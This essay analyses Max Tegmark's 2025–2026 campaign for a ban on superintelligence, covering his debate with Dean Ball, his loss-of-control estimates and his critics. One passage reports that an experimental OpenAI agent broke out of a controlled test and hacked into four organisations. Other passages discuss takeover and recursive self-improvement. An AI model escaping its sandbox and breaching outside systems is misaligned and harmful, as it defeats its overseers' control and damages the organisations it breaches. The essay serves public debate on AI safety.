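In his November 2025 talk, Tegmark combined this argument with vericoding. Developers would train very powerful networks and use them to discover new algorithms and write those algorithms as code with proofs. They would deploy only the code that passes a proof checker, not the networks themselves. He cited the success rates from the vericoding benchmark as evidence of progress.

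The difficulty is that a network that can find new algorithms in many fields, and prove things about them, is already intelligent and general. If it also plans and runs its own experiments, it is autonomous too, and so has all three powers. Tegmark wouldn't deploy the network, but somebody would still have to run it to find the algorithms.

In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent broke out of what should have been a controlled test. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Tegmark said it had worked on its task for four and a half days before hacking its way onto the internet and into four other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. He called the incident a "canary in the coal mine". It is also a problem for his own plan, because OpenAI had only launched the agent internally. Developers who follow the plan will need very secure laboratories, and verified software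 could help secure them.

### A ban until scientists agree

In October 2025, FLI published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until scientists widely agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and there was "strong public buy-in". The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

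Tegmark has said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. In the poll that accompanied the statement, 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible and 64% wanted them to wait until it was provably safe and controllable. To reach 95%, he seems to have counted the remaining 31% as opponents of the race too.

That November, he defended the statement in a debate with Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan (Doom Debates, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, 2025). The transcript, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, sets out Tegmark's position in more detail than his short talks do.

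Ball's main objection was that any legal definition of superintelligence would also cover useful systems. His example was an AI better than anyone at mathematics, coding and legal reasoning, which he expected by about 2030 and didn't consider inherently dangerous. Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. He said it could instead list the harms society won't accept, such as the overthrow of the government, and require companies to show independent experts that the risk is small enough. He said that builders of nuclear reactors must calculate a meltdown risk below one in 10,000 years before they start construction. He added that the statement was deliberately vague because it was meant to create the political will for experts to work out the details.

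Ball pointed out that this was a licensing scheme, not a ban, and doubted that it would work, because nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators check that turbine blades and other parts meet known standards, rather than asking for proof that a plane will never crash. No such standards exist yet for a general AI system. Tegmark accepted that probably nobody could make a safety case for superintelligence today, so his scheme would in effect ban it until the science improved. He was content to use controllable tools for 20 years if it took that long.

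Ball also argued that researchers must build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. Under a ban, only an approved group could do this, and he thought such a monopoly might be dangerous. The statement has a serious gap here, because it makes lifting the ban depend on a scientific consensus without specifying who may do the experiments that could produce one.

They also disagreed about when to regulate. Ball preferred to let standards develop from experience and have lawsuits deal with harm in the meantime, though he conceded that lawsuits are little use against the worst outcomes. Tegmark repeated his argument from *Life 3.0* that learning from mistakes fails when even one mistake is too many. His favourite precedent was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He wrongly said that it had harmed over 100,000 American babies.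 Roughly 10,000 children were affected, nearly all of them born in other countries. The true history supports his argument better, because an American official had kept the drug from being approved in the US by asking for more safety data.

### What are the odds?

In 2025 Tegmark and three MIT students estimated a high chance that people would lose control of AI systems far more capable than themselves, and Tegmark asked companies to calculate the odds of this for their own systems. In the debate he put his figure at over 90%, assuming companies could legally launch a superintelligence without meeting any safety standards. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at 0.01%. Ball later said he had made this number up on the spot because he didn't consider the concept serious.

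Part of the gap comes from the two men answering different questions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone launches a superintelligence in the next decade, and a 90% chance that people lose control if that happens. The chance of losing control in that decade is then 9%. If one in ten such failures led to mass death, the chance of mass death would be 0.9%, which is still 90 times Ball's figure but far below 90%.

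Any such estimate depends on assumptions about how capable the systems are and how people supervise them and respond when something starts to go wrong. Ball complained that people often model AI as a meteor hitting a static society, when societies actually adapt. He also thought that no leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide wouldn't have sold it either if they had understood what it did. He invited anyone with a better idea for controlling superintelligence to publish it so that others could check it. Publishing such ideas is a sensible way to improve the estimate, but a regulator who asked companies for these odds would still have to decide whose assumptions to accept.

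### From a third stage of life to a rival species

By July 2026 Tegmark had added a more specific demand, telling Democracy Now! that nobody should be allowed to do "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI builds its own successor without human help. In the debate, Ball had said that people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, without a runaway process. Tegmark agreed but said that a human had always been in the loop. He compared self-improvement without a human to a nuclear explosion, where one splitting atom sets off two more, then four, then eight.

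Shortly after President Trump said that whoever wins with AI is going to win, Tegmark said that whoever builds superintelligence first "will lose and take the rest of the world with them". He doesn't think a US ban would hand victory to China. In his view, the Chinese government likes to be in control and would never let a company build something that could overthrow it. As evidence, he cited China's rules on AI companions and on labelling AI-generated content. These rules show that China is willing to regulate AI companies, but not that its leaders share his view of superintelligence.

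Others had moved in his direction by the autumn. As Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a permanent ban on superintelligence, which goes further than FLI's conditional one. Ten days later, The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI development should slow down. Tegmark didn't soften his position, and in October the Italian headline of Zazoom's *Max Tegmark lancia l’allarme sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2026) had him calling Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman prisoners of the same race.

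That month he also told the physicist Brian Keating that superintelligent AI would be a new species because it could retain its complexity and copy itself, according to InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026). These criteria almost exactly match the definition of life he used in *Life 3.0* (2017) to describe future machines as a third stage of life. He now uses that definition to ask why people should agree to stop being in charge of the planet.

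| Question | Tegmark in 2017 | Tegmark in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Should anyone build superintelligence? | People should discuss which future they want | Not until scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it |
| Who should build it? | He left this open, and his twelve futures differ on it | Nobody yet; later, a company that has convinced independent experts |
| When? | Nobody knows, so safety research should start early | When people can control it, even if that takes 20 years |

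Tegmark still sees promise in superintelligence. MIT News quotes him telling the Guardian that if people could build and control it, it "could be the greatest empowerment moment in human history". The biggest change is in how much time he thinks is left. In 2017 he could cite a median guess of 2055 for human-level AI. By 2026 he was citing company leaders who mostly expected it within two years. He had also come to believe that people were closer to building superintelligence than to controlling it, so starting safety research early was no longer enough if the work would not be finished in time.

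### Fairy tales and other kinds of safety

Some critics think there is nothing to ban. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argued that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or even whether it is possible. He thinks larger language models won't be nearly enough, and that self-improving AI is a story futurists have told since the 1960s. Jerry Kaplan told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that the "doomers" had misjudged the danger.

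Tegmark replies to such doubts that six years before the debate, most professors he knew thought AI was decades away from mastering language. He also says he would be just as concerned if superintelligence took ten years instead of three. The professors' mistake shows that experts can be badly wrong, but they could be wrong in either direction. Newport's dismissal of self-improvement is harder to accept now that AI is proving new theorems and companies are using it to replace some of their own programmers. If Newport is right anyway, a ban would do little harm, unless Ball is right that it would also cover useful systems.

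Other critics take the danger seriously but don't expect proofs to be ready in time. Hatfield-Dodds, for example, wants safety work on the neural networks that people will deploy anyway. Ball wanted researchers to design tests that would reassure people like Tegmark, and expected the companies to run them even without a law requiring it. Bengio signed both FLI's letter and its statement, but Goldman (2026) reported that Bengio's new research had made him more optimistic about AI safety "by a big margin".

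Tegmark and Omohundro argued in 2023 that tests can never rule out remaining problems. But the drug trials Tegmark uses as a model for AI law are tests, so his standard for legislation is lower than his standard for research. Someone who thinks provably safe AI is hopeless could therefore still support the law he wants. It is less clear whether statistical evidence would be enough to lift the proposed ban on superintelligence, because the statement calling for the ban requires a consensus but doesn't specify what that consensus should be based on.

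### Researcher and campaigner

Interviewers tend to present Tegmark in both his roles. The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) introduced him as the head of FLI and a professor doing AI research at MIT. He cited the second role himself when he told Democracy Now! that the first to build superintelligence would lose, saying that he was speaking "from my expertise as a scientist, an AI researcher". He then argued that in a zoo the smarter species is not the one in the cages. The analogy may be fair, but none of his group's papers on maps, circles or proofs supports it, and listeners could easily think that they do.

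Part of Mitchell's criticism of the pause letter was that it promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI". The same worry applies to the estimate of the chance of losing control, because Tegmark campaigns for a ban and helped produce a result that supports one. He wants experts with no financial stake to judge the companies' safety claims, and by the same reasoning, people with no stake in the campaign should check his group's estimate.

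Some evidence also suggests that the campaign hasn't dictated the research. Tegmark's hopes for trustworthy AI depend partly on being able to read what a network has learned, yet in 2025 the team he advised published its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders.
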